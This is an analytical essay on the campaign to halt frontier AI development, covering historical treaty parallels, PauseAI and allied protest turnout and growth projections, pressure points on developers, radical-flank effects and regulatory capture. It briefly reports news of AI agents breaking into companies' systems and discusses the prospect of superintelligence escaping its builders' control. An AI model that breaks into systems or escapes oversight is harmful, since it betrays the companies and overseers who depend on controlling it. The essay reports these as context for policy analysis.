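| Full test ban, 1996 | Over 1 million signatures in Kazakhstan | All tests | Not in force | 42 years | Voluntary restraint so far |
| Whaling, 1982 | Rallies of thousands | Commercial whaling | US yes; Japan and USSR after a delay | 10 years | Mostly; three countries resumed |
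| Ozone chemicals, 1987 | Some consumer boycotts | CFCs | Yes | 13 years | Yes |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | Over 1 million signatures in France | Future mining | Yes | About 13 years | Yes |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Weapons barely in use | Yes | 6 years | Largely |
| Landmines, 1997 | Coalition of groups, few marches | Anti-personnel mines | No | 5 years | Five members left |
| Human cloning, 2005 | None | Nothing binding | No | 8 years | No known births |
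| ACTA, 2012 | Tens of thousands; over 2 million signatures | The agreement itself | Not applicable | 6 months | Yes |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Coalition of groups | Nothing, by nuclear-armed states | No | 10 years | Only among states without the bomb |
| Autonomous weapons, 2013 onwards | Coalition of groups | Nothing | No | 13 years so far | – |
| Climate strikes, 2019 | 7.6 million worldwide (0.1%) | No new binding limits | No | No agreement | Emissions rose |

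No movement in the table won a binding agreement in which rival great powers gave up a technology they thought decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted binding limits on weapons in four of these cases, but each time they kept the long-range nuclear missiles or the underground tests that their security depended on. The 1958 testing moratorium went further, because each side relied on tests to improve its bombs, but either government could end it at will, and one of them did.

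The biggest movements did not win the strictest bans. The nuclear freeze campaign drew a million people in one city and had the support of most of the country, but won none of its specific demands. The campaigns over Antarctica and landmines had far fewer marchers and won complete prohibitions. The size of the protests mattered less than what powerful states stood to lose, much as the strength of the movement mattered less than national politics in the disputes over nuclear power.

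Governments can change their minds about which weapons are decisive. Kohl's conservative allies considered the Pershing IA missiles essential until he gave them up, and Nixon renounced weapons that his predecessors had spent decades developing. In both cases the leader already had a reason to think the country would be safe without them. Campaigners for an AI halt would have to persuade leaders of the same thing while the race was still on. If they are right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, they would also have less time than the eight or nine years that the treaties of 1963 and 1987 took.

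Campaigners for an AI halt have one argument that the nuclear freeze movement lacked. Fallout gave each superpower a reason to stop testing that did not depend on trusting the other, because its tests were contaminating its own citizens. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to believe that superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, they would have a similar reason to stop. But fallout was easier to believe in, because by 1959 scientists were measuring it in wheat and milk in the northern United States.

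## How large is the movement to halt frontier AI, and how fast is it growing?

The movement is very small, but it has grown quickly in London. Its biggest rally there, on 21 November 2026, drew about 1,000 people by the highest count. American rallies have drawn between two dozen and several hundred. PauseAI UK, which organises most of the London protests, estimates that its crowds double roughly every seven months. At that rate, a London march would draw 3.5% of the British population in 2033, but some prominent forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

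### What the groups want

PauseAI has the widest reach and the most specific demand, which it sets out in a proposed treaty. It keeps to lawful marches, lobbying and conferences. PauseAI US makes much the same demand, but da Rui and Fournes describe it as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach.

Stop AI, a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area, goes further and wants a permanent ban. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to jail for it. This is civil disobedience in Sharp's sense, though very few people take part. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI had already broken with him and restated its commitment to nonviolence.

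The "Stop the AI Race" rallies target the companies directly. On 11 July 2026, marchers met outside OpenAI's headquarters and walked to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Photos*). Some carried a giant PauseAI banner, so the two groups' supporters overlap.

Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkout, is newer and has broader aims. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders launched it in August 2026, according to KQED. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with recruiting millions of people in 2026 and building a coalition in 2027. The group would then press candidates in the 2028 elections to support "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", and wants binding federal rules by 1 January 2030. These would include a legal barrier to dangerous AI, but the plan does not include a treaty.

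In Britain, Pull the Plug focuses mostly on harms that AI is already causing. Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, one of Extinction Rebellion's founders, set it up at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's report from the February march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They want citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how companies develop AI. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for the December march it led with Extinction Rebellion, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons for regulation, but does not call for a halt.

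Joint marches draw bigger crowds but make the message less clear. According to Transformer, the February march included illustrators who feared for their livelihoods, people worried about the water that data centres use, and a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI instead of a ban. PauseAI UK estimates that its supporters made up about half of the crowd. Da Rui and Fournes worry about this kind of drift and want to keep the movement focused on catastrophic risk, which probably reduces turnout.

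### Counting the crowds

| Date in 2026 | Place | Organisers | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | 300 at its peak; 500 over the whole day |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Hundreds |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | San Francisco, one of about 50 sites | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
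| 1 November | Berlin | PauseAI Germany | About 90 |
| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" or around 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds |

The two figures for February measure different things. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300" marchers, close to Transformer's estimate of the crowd at its largest. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including an assembly after the march. The figure of 300 is closer to what Chenoweth calls peak participation, but it is also uncertain. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, has said the crowd was too big to see all at once.

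The November figure of 1,000 matters more because every projection starts from it, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from Mills, writing on a small AI news site, who also reports that PauseAI described the rally as its largest to date. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language article from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes hundreds of people marching that weekend. Both reports could be right if the crowd was 900, but it might also have been half that.

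The American rallies did not grow between July and October. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) reports that about two dozen people protested in September outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference. The October walkout brought a similar number of people to OpenAI. Both protests were smaller than the July march, but they were on weekdays and the march was on a Saturday, so people's working hours may partly explain the fall.

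The October walkout took place across about 50 cities and campuses. Dozens of students took part at one site, a state university campus north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If the average site drew 30 people, the national total was about 1,500, more than attended the London rally a month later.

### Money and countries

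da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total resources since 2023 at under $600,000, not counting PauseAI US. On that budget it has set up groups in more than 15 countries and attracted thousands of supporters. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. When they wrote, PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026 and was asking for more.

Da Rui and Fournes take the low budget as a sign of how much more they could do with proper funding. Miller has said that the size of a PauseAI UK protest depends heavily on the work that goes into organising it. A rally in February 2025 was smaller than the trend would suggest because he was busy with other things. But the low budget may also be a sign of weakness, since a movement whose turnout depends this much on one organiser's availability does not yet have much momentum of its own.

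The movement has spread slowly to new countries. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reports that PauseAI supporters had protested in 13 countries by May 2024. Two years later the organisation was active in only a few more. Most of the growth has been in London, which has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and hundreds of researchers in the city work on AI safety, so London's growth may be a poor guide to growth in other British cities, let alone in the United States.

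Fewer people are committed to the movement than join its crowds. Earlier in 2026 Miller counted about 20 volunteers in Britain who spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably turned up when asked. He hopes for 10,000. He put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the economy at about 20% with the staff he had, and about 50% with a staff of ten.

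### Extrapolating from London

If a crowd of N₀ people doubles every d months, the time it takes to reach N is

t = d × log₂(N / N₀)

Growing from 1,000 people to 2.4 million, which is 3.5% of Britain's population, requires 11.2 doublings. At seven months each, that would take about six and a half years, until June 2033.

Miller called the seven-month figure rough and did not want anyone to rely on the exact number. The rallies of February and November 2026, held 8.7 months apart, give another estimate, but it depends on which counts we compare.

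| Assumption | Doubling time | Crowd at the end of 2027 | Date it reaches 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only PauseAI's half of the February crowd counts: 150 to 1,000 | 3.2 months | 18,000 | November 2029 |
| Peak figure for February: 300 to 1,000 | 5.0 months | 6,300 | August 2031 |
| PauseAI UK's estimate | 7 months | 3,700 | June 2033 |
| Whole-day figure for February: 500 to 1,000 | 8.7 months | 2,900 | January 2035 |
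| Lower figure for November: 300 to 500 | 11.9 months | 1,100 | December 2038 |

Reasonable readings of the same two rallies therefore give dates from 2029 to 2038. All of these dates rest on the optimistic assumption that the growth rate will hold through eleven or twelve more doublings.

A movement could influence politics long before it reached 2.4 million people. The Tea Party rallies that shifted votes in 2010 drew 0.14% to 0.26% of the American population, which in Britain would be about 97,000 to 179,000 people. If turnout in London doubled every seven months from 1,000, it would reach the lower figure in the autumn of 2030 and the higher one in the spring of 2031.

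We have no trend to extrapolate for the United States, whose government matters more for a treaty. If we generously assume that 500 people marched in San Francisco in July and that American crowds also double every seven months, they would reach 12 million, or 3.5% of the population, in early 2035.

### Why the curve could bend

Growth from a tiny base usually slows, because the first recruits are the easiest to find and each later doubling has to reach people who care less. PauseAI UK's explanation of its own growth implies the same. The group describes the public as a bell curve of how much evidence each person needs before worrying about superhuman AI, with AI progress pushing more and more people past their threshold.

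If AI progress moves the threshold along that curve at a steady pace, the number of worried people grows by a smaller factor with each standard deviation (the usual unit of spread). Moving from four standard deviations out to three multiplies the number by about 43, and the next three steps, which end at the middle, multiply it by about 17, 7 and 3. Faster AI progress could make up for some of this slowdown, but growth eventually levels off because there are only so many people.

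The school climate strikes grew rapidly and then stopped growing. Greta Thunberg began alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, and thirteen months later organisers counted 7.6 million strikers around the world. On average, the number doubled every two and a half weeks, far faster than anything in PauseAI's record. That rate could not have lasted, since it would have put all of humanity on strike by the spring of 2020. Participation peaked in September 2019, and the pandemic then kept people at home.

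PauseAI is counting on a sudden surge of that kind. Da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler to describe a burst of participation far beyond a movement's usual base. PauseAI UK imagines a million people marching in Westminster, but only after an AI catastrophe that doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

September 2026 was a small test of this idea. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about unsafe development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10%, and Irreplaceable used his statement to promote its walkout. News of AI agents breaking into companies' systems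 added to the alarm.

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), a London newspaper article, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days, but gives no source for the number. Miller told the paper that only two people, including him, came to the first British protest in 2023, and that after Coxon's warning "suddenly the message clicks".

The very well-publicised warning from inside the industry had only a modest effect on protest turnout. With a seven-month doubling time, February's crowd of 300 would have grown to about 710 by 21 November without the warning. A turnout of 1,000 is 40% above that, and a turnout in the hundreds might be no better than the trend. If 20,000 people signed up in September, at most one in twenty came to the rally, though some of them may live far from London. Two months is a short time to get people who signed up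 to march, so the full effect may come later.

### Concern is common and protest is rare

Public worry about AI is widespread. In a poll of 2,000 American adults published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Gallup, which does not campaign on AI, found earlier that year that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In Britain, 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans in a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, which lobbies for such a ban.

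These polls predate the warnings of September 2026, so support may be higher now. They also probably overstate support for a halt, because respondents gave up nothing by answering and were not asked whether the United States should stop if China might not. The nuclear freeze had 72% support in 1983 and still failed, because few people chose candidates based on it.

Few people march about it either. If 64% of American adults want to hold back superhuman AI, that is about 170 million people. The October walkout mobilised roughly one in 70,000 of them, even if it drew 50 people to each of its 50 sites.

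Americans are at least as willing to protest as they were in 2018. *Protest in Trump's America* (Fisher 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey of more than 23,000 people in which 16% said they had taken part in a protest and another 28% said they wanted to. In a 2018 poll, taken at what Fisher considers a high point for protest, 12% said they had taken part. The 16% amounts to about 43 million adults, across all causes. If one in a thousand of them joined a protest against frontier AI, that would be 43,000 people, many times more than have done so on any day so far.

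The survey gives some idea of where those people might come from, since adults under 30 were the most likely to have protested. However, Fisher's surveys of marchers found that the big demonstrations against Trump drew an older, mostly white and highly educated crowd. Younger protesters care more about other causes, such as Gaza and racial justice. Irreplaceable's focus on campuses therefore looks sensible. Jobs may be the easiest way to interest students, since 35% of graduates in a British survey think AI threatens their career prospects, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. But graduates worried about finding work may want retraining or a tax on AI companies more than a treaty.

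People who fear extinction from AI can be extremely committed. Huck profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to volunteer for PauseAI and helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. A few hundred people like her can keep an organisation going for years, but they are too few for a mass protest, and the 28% who would like to protest about something have many other causes to choose from.

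### How much time the movement has

Rehman thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. If PauseAI UK kept growing at its estimated rate, its London rallies would draw about 10,000 people by then.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of how soon advanced AI will arrive. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

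Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for such a large claim. Measurements of AI's abilities point the same way, though. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published ten days later, METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

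AI's measured abilities are therefore doubling about twice as fast as PauseAI UK's crowds. If both trends continued until June 2033, when the crowds would reach 2.4 million, AI systems could complete tasks that take a person 50,000 years. That figure is not a reliable forecast, which is a good reason to distrust the date for the crowds as well.

The deadline is not fixed either. AI that can replace researchers would not necessarily escape human control, so a halt in 2029 might still be worthwhile, as might Irreplaceable's target of binding rules by 2030. PauseAI UK also expects AI progress to be the main cause of its own growth, in which case faster progress would bring bigger crowds. Events in September gave that idea some support in London and almost none in San Francisco.

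London crowds would have to double about every five weeks to reach 2.4 million by the end of 2027. The climate strikes grew faster than that worldwide for more than a year but ended without a new treaty.

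## Where could a mass campaign put pressure on frontier AI development?

Frontier developers depend very little on the people who march against them, but they do need researchers, chips, electricity, land, customers, investors and lawmakers who leave them alone. Since the start of 2025, campaigners have targeted most of these. Local opponents of data centres, who object mainly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, have disrupted the most investment.

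### Sharp's theory of power

Gene Sharp is best known for the idea that rulers hold power only while people consent, and that people can withdraw their consent, according to *198 Ways To Seize Power, Without Anyone Getting Hurt*, an article based on an interview with him. Sharp's *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, a pamphlet he wrote for Burmese rebels, illustrates this with a Chinese fable. An old man lives on fruit that his monkeys gather, until a small monkey asks whether he planted the trees. He didn't, so the monkeys leave and he starves.

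Sharp thought a campaign could succeed in four ways. In conversion, opponents come to agree with it. In accommodation, they still disagree but give way because resisting would be worse for them. In coercion, they want to resist but can't, because too many of the people they rely on have stopped cooperating. Disintegration, which Sharp added in a 1997 edition of *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, goes further and leaves no functioning organisation to surrender.

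South Africa shows how pressure can work through intermediaries. In July 1985 Black residents of Port Elizabeth stopped buying from white-owned shops to demand that troops leave the townships and that public facilities open to everyone. Few shopkeepers needed to change their minds about apartheid to feel the loss of business. The shopkeepers pressed the authorities to negotiate, and in November the government released the boycott's jailed leaders in return for a truce over Christmas, which was a form of accommodation. Foreign banks had meanwhile come closer to coercion by refusing to renew their loans, which forced South Africa to suspend debt repayments.

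The South African government declared a national state of emergency in June 1986 and broke the boycott, and it legalised the African National Congress only in 1990. Still, the white business owners whom Chenoweth cites as an example of defection mattered because the government relied on their taxes and investment, while they relied on Black workers and customers. A campaign against frontier AI needs to find people in a similar position.

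*The Politics of Gene Sharp* (2020) describes scholars who resent any criticism of Sharp and left-wing writers who consider him a tool of American foreign policy. *Gene Sharp and Social Movements* makes the more useful criticism that a theory about strategy can miss that people also act out of emotion and belief. For AI, the bigger limitation of Sharp's theory is that developers don't need most people's consent from day to day.

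| Pillar of support | What developers get from it | How easily they could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Ideas, code and judgement | Slowly, by hiring, and increasingly with AI |
| Chip suppliers | Processors for training | Hardly at all in the short run |
| Power companies and host communities | Electricity and land | By moving elsewhere, with some delay |
| Customers | Revenue | Easily, if only a few leave |
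| Investors | Money that revenue does not yet cover | With difficulty, as few are large enough |
| Legislators | Freedom to train without a licence | Not at all, but legislators act slowly |

### Research staff

OpenAI's employees have shown that staff can overrule the people in charge of a frontier developer. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. But the employees used this power to keep the company on its existing course, and many owned shares that would lose much of their value in a halt.

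The best-known staff revolt against an AI project took place at Google in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, notably Palantir, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

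Staff have kept pressing tech companies to limit their military work, with mixed results. Microsoft fired several employees who had protested against its work for the Israeli military, including a group that occupied an executive's office. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after press reports about surveillance of Palestinians. In February 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government punished Anthropic anyway, and OpenAI took a Pentagon contract.

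All of these disputes were about who could use a product. Employees have not yet forced a developer to stop making its systems more capable, which is a much larger demand because that work is their job. Some also believe that if their company stopped alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he publicly warned in September about the risk of extinction. Resignations like Jacob Coxon's get attention, but they also leave fewer worried employees in positions where they could refuse to do the work.

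### What happens when AI does the work

Staff may soon lose some of this power as AI agents become able to do more of their work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

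This does not mean AI does 46% of the laboratory's research, because staff choose what to hand over, and a task of a few hours is a small part of a project that takes months. A large walkout in 2026 would therefore still do serious damage. But monitoring is one of the jobs a laboratory would most need to cover if its staff walked out during a training run. The median OpenAI researcher also used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which the company would keep if the researcher left.

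Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and needs 500 to keep its main project going. A strike would stop the project only if more than half of the researchers joined. If AI doubled each researcher's output, 250 would be enough to continue, so more than three-quarters would have to strike. If AI quadrupled their output, more than seven-eighths would have to strike.

If AI took over the routine tasks and left a few dozen people doing what it could not, each of them could also become harder to replace for a while. That would favour campaigners who could persuade a few senior researchers, but a mass movement has no particular advantage in doing that.

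### Customers, investors and suppliers

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first over an OpenAI executive's donation to a group supporting President Trump. The campaign grew sharply after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States roughly quadrupled in a day, and the organisers claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. OpenAI soon added limits on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract.

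That was quick accommodation, but many of those customers moved to Claude, made by Anthropic, another frontier developer, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart. A boycott of one company over its conduct can work because customers have alternatives, but for the same reason it does little to slow the industry. To support a halt, customers would have to give up all the leading systems, or at least stop paying for new ones. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even 1.5 million people were only about one in 600.

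Investors have faced less pressure, and nobody has built a disinvestment campaign against frontier developers comparable to the one against apartheid. The nearest success came in May 2025, when OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. It did so after objections from former employees, charities and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general mattered most, because they could have blocked the plan. That October, OpenAI still got a legal structure that suited its investors.

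Chip suppliers would be the hardest companies to replace, but they are also the hardest for the public to pressure. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML sell to companies, so shoppers have little to boycott, and their staff have not organised against frontier AI. A government can order them to stop selling, as the Dutch government has done with some of ASML's exports to China, but campaigners would have to win over the government first.

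### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has spread much faster than the movement for a halt. The number of active local groups opposing them in the United States rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The total fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

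These totals overstate the damage because they count projects that may open a few months late alongside cancelled ones. A developer blocked in one county can also build in the next. Even so, the groups have reached people with the power to stop projects, as opponents of nuclear power did in West Germany.

Voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Only another vote can lift the ban. About ten times as many people voted for the ban as attended PauseAI's November rally in London, based on the highest count of 1,000 attendees.

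States have been more cautious. In April, Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres by 79 votes to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reported that Governor Janet Mills wanted an exemption for a project at a former mill. She vetoed the bill. In South Dakota, a similar bill died in committee after power-plant owners, data-centre developers and the governor opposed it (WBUR, 2026). Power companies are a pillar of support with a reason to fight for developers, because they gain from selling them electricity.

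In July, New York imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while officials write new rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, which applied to data centres above 20 megawatts. New York has hardly any data centres, according to the headline of an Associated Press report by Izaguirre (2026), so the order has little effect on the industry. The largest AI sites are in places such as Texas, Tennessee and Indiana.

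The groups' motives also limit what they can do for a treaty. People are collecting signatures because of electricity prices, water, noise and air pollution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot*. A developer that paid for its own power plant and recycled its water might satisfy many of them. A ban on new buildings also wouldn't stop anybody from training a more capable system in an existing one, but it would slow the growth of computing power, which could give negotiators more time.

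### Legislators

Campaigners have had most success with legislators when asking them to reject a proposal. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Campaign groups, including PauseAI US, organised phone calls to senators, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Many state officials of both parties had also objected, so the calls probably did not decide the vote.

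Getting legislators to adopt a policy is slower. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, says that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the risks of superintelligence (in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). PauseAI tries to make up for this with large numbers of emails. Its tool lets supporters email a representative in under a minute, and a campaign across twelve national groups produced thousands.

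Da Rui and Fournes argue that legislators judge such messages more by how many arrive and how committed the senders seem than by how well they are written. A one-minute email is weak evidence of commitment. The clearest result they report came after PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament in February. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through parliament, suggested extending the act's code of practice towards conditional restrictions on development above certain levels of capability. His suggestion is still far from a binding halt.

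### Blockades, hunger strikes and trials

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. Police offered to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain and cited them, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The blockade can't have disrupted much work because it was a Saturday.

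The trial seemed likely to draw more publicity than the blockade. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, planned a necessity defence, the argument that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, but a court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF. A jury convicted her in June 2026 of interfering with a business, trespassing and two other offences. She served a two-week sentence, and Democracy Now! interviewed her in jail as probably the first person imprisoned for protesting against AI development.

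In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Neither action hurt the company much, and a jail sentence for a 69-year-old mostly shows other people what they might risk by joining.

Hunger strikes appeal to the conscience of a company's leaders, so they depend on conversion. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Two others did so for shorter periods outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, Michael Trazzi, wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did. Neither company met the strikers' demands. The following January, Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support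 a pause if every company and country joined. He had long favoured international cooperation, so the strike may have made no difference to his view, and getting every company and country to join is the hard part.

### Violence and the radical flank

A movement's radical flank is the part that uses more extreme methods than the rest. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments, with a total of 2,772 participants, on how a radical flank affects support for moderate groups. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. Reading about the radical group increased support for the moderate group, which seemed more reasonable by comparison. The radical group's tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but its more extreme aims did not.

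A real protest gave a similar result. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

Other experiments found that extreme tactics reduce support for the movement that uses them. Riots in Barcelona in May 2016 also reduced support for the 15-M protest movement, which people associated with the rioters. The riots broke out during a survey, and Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza found that support was about 12 points lower among people interviewed afterwards than among those interviewed before.

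These findings fit together if moderates benefit from radicals only when the public can tell them apart. Making that distinction clear is a problem for PauseAI. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at Altman's house. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the man had no role in the group, but he had posted on its public chat server. The same month someone fired shots into an Indianapolis councillor's home and left a note opposing data centres.

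PauseAI insists on nonviolence, publicly disowns anyone who advocates violence and refuses to work with them. Da Rui and Fournes think that an association with violence would be catastrophic unless the group acted quickly. This policy is the group's strongest safeguard because it gives journalists and politicians a clear distinction to report. It can't prevent a frightened person from acting alone, and a group that tells people they may all die within years should expect some to consider extreme measures.

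### Party politics

A halt needs support that outlasts one government, so it would suffer if it became the policy of only one party. American opinion on climate change split along party lines over several decades, and the nuclear freeze became a Democratic policy shortly before the Democrats lost 49 states in the 1984 presidential election. AI is not yet as partisan an issue. Legislators from both parties introduced bills to pause data centres across 14 states in early 2026, according to Data Center Watch. But the best-known national bill is by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the most left-wing members of Congress.

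PauseAI tries to use language and choose partners that people across the mainstream can accept, and speakers from four political families took part in its Brussels conference. That is a sound policy for a European organisation, but PauseAI has much less control over what happens in the United States. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, though most Americans won't notice the difference between the names. Irreplaceable, which organised the most events in the United States, drew its founders from climate, civil rights and union groups, which conservatives will probably see as left-wing.

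### Drift into hostility to AI in general

Kaufmyn told Democracy Now! that AI may kill everyone and that it has fuelled war in Gaza, surveillance, unemployment and suicides. Many supporters have similarly mixed motives. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

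To keep its message consistent, PauseAI makes every national group sign a charter and a licence to use its name, and the central organisation can withdraw the licence. Groups pass important press requests to the centre and avoid general anti-AI sentiment so that people don't dismiss them as Luddites. These rules should work on national groups that contradict the central demand, but they don't bind the people who come to a march, and by mid-2026 PauseAI had not finished taking control of the groups' websites and social media accounts.

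PauseAI also recruits through the grievances it wants to keep separate. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses fear of unemployment to start a conversation about catastrophe. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who joined the February march over present harms came to support a pause on their own, which is encouraging but is the organisers' own account. Keeping grievances separate also has a drawback. PauseAI keeps its distance from data-centre opponents, partly because the industry portrays some of them as saboteurs or foreign agents, and so it misses out on the largest group of Americans already organised against any part of the AI industry.

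### Capture

Some people who fear superintelligence still oppose building a mass movement because they expect somebody more skilled to take it over. They argue that campaigners create public demand to "do something" about AI, but the people who write the law will decide what that demand produces, and companies and politicians are more experienced at politics than campaigners are. A group of leading developers might set up a body to regulate the industry, get its own members exempted in the name of safety research, and shut out everyone else. The race would then continue with fewer competitors and with government approval.

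Critics often cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control American railways, as an example of a regulator captured by its industry. By many accounts it came to protect the railways from competition, though historians disagree about how far they captured it. There are early signs that the AI industry is also trying to influence its regulation. Its investors and executives have put more than $100 million into a political fund that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, and has said the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic may well mean this, but a movement that relied on its money would still find it hard to object to a treaty that exempted Anthropic.

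PauseAI replies that a specific demand is harder to hijack than general anger, because supporters can see when a proposal falls short of it. It also wants members trained to watch for such attempts. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies, a colleague with experience in climate campaigning warned that the companies could use them as cover, as businesses had used green labels.

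The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A halt on training above a stated threshold is easier to check than a promise of "responsible AI", and an exemption for safety research would be noticeable. But PauseAI's structure protects only PauseAI, while officials would negotiate the exemptions in private, after most supporters had stopped paying attention, and each exemption would probably look minor. American involvement with the nuclear issue declined after the 1963 test ban, even though the treaty still allowed underground testing.

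Capture is also a reason for caution about any AI regulation, including rules that experts negotiate without a mass movement. Without organised supporters, nobody outside government and industry would have much power to object to a bad exemption. The capture argument therefore applies more strongly to a large, loosely organised movement that wants action of any kind than to a smaller one that would rather see a weak treaty fail.

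## Could pressure in some countries bind all the countries that matter?

Pressure in some countries could bind the others only if the other leading governments have their own reasons to stop. American or British campaigners can't vote out China's leaders or organise strikes at its laboratories, but they can change what their own government offers China and how far Beijing believes the offer. If Beijing doesn't fear the technology too, a government that gives in to its own protesters may hand China the lead.

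### Bargaining at two tables

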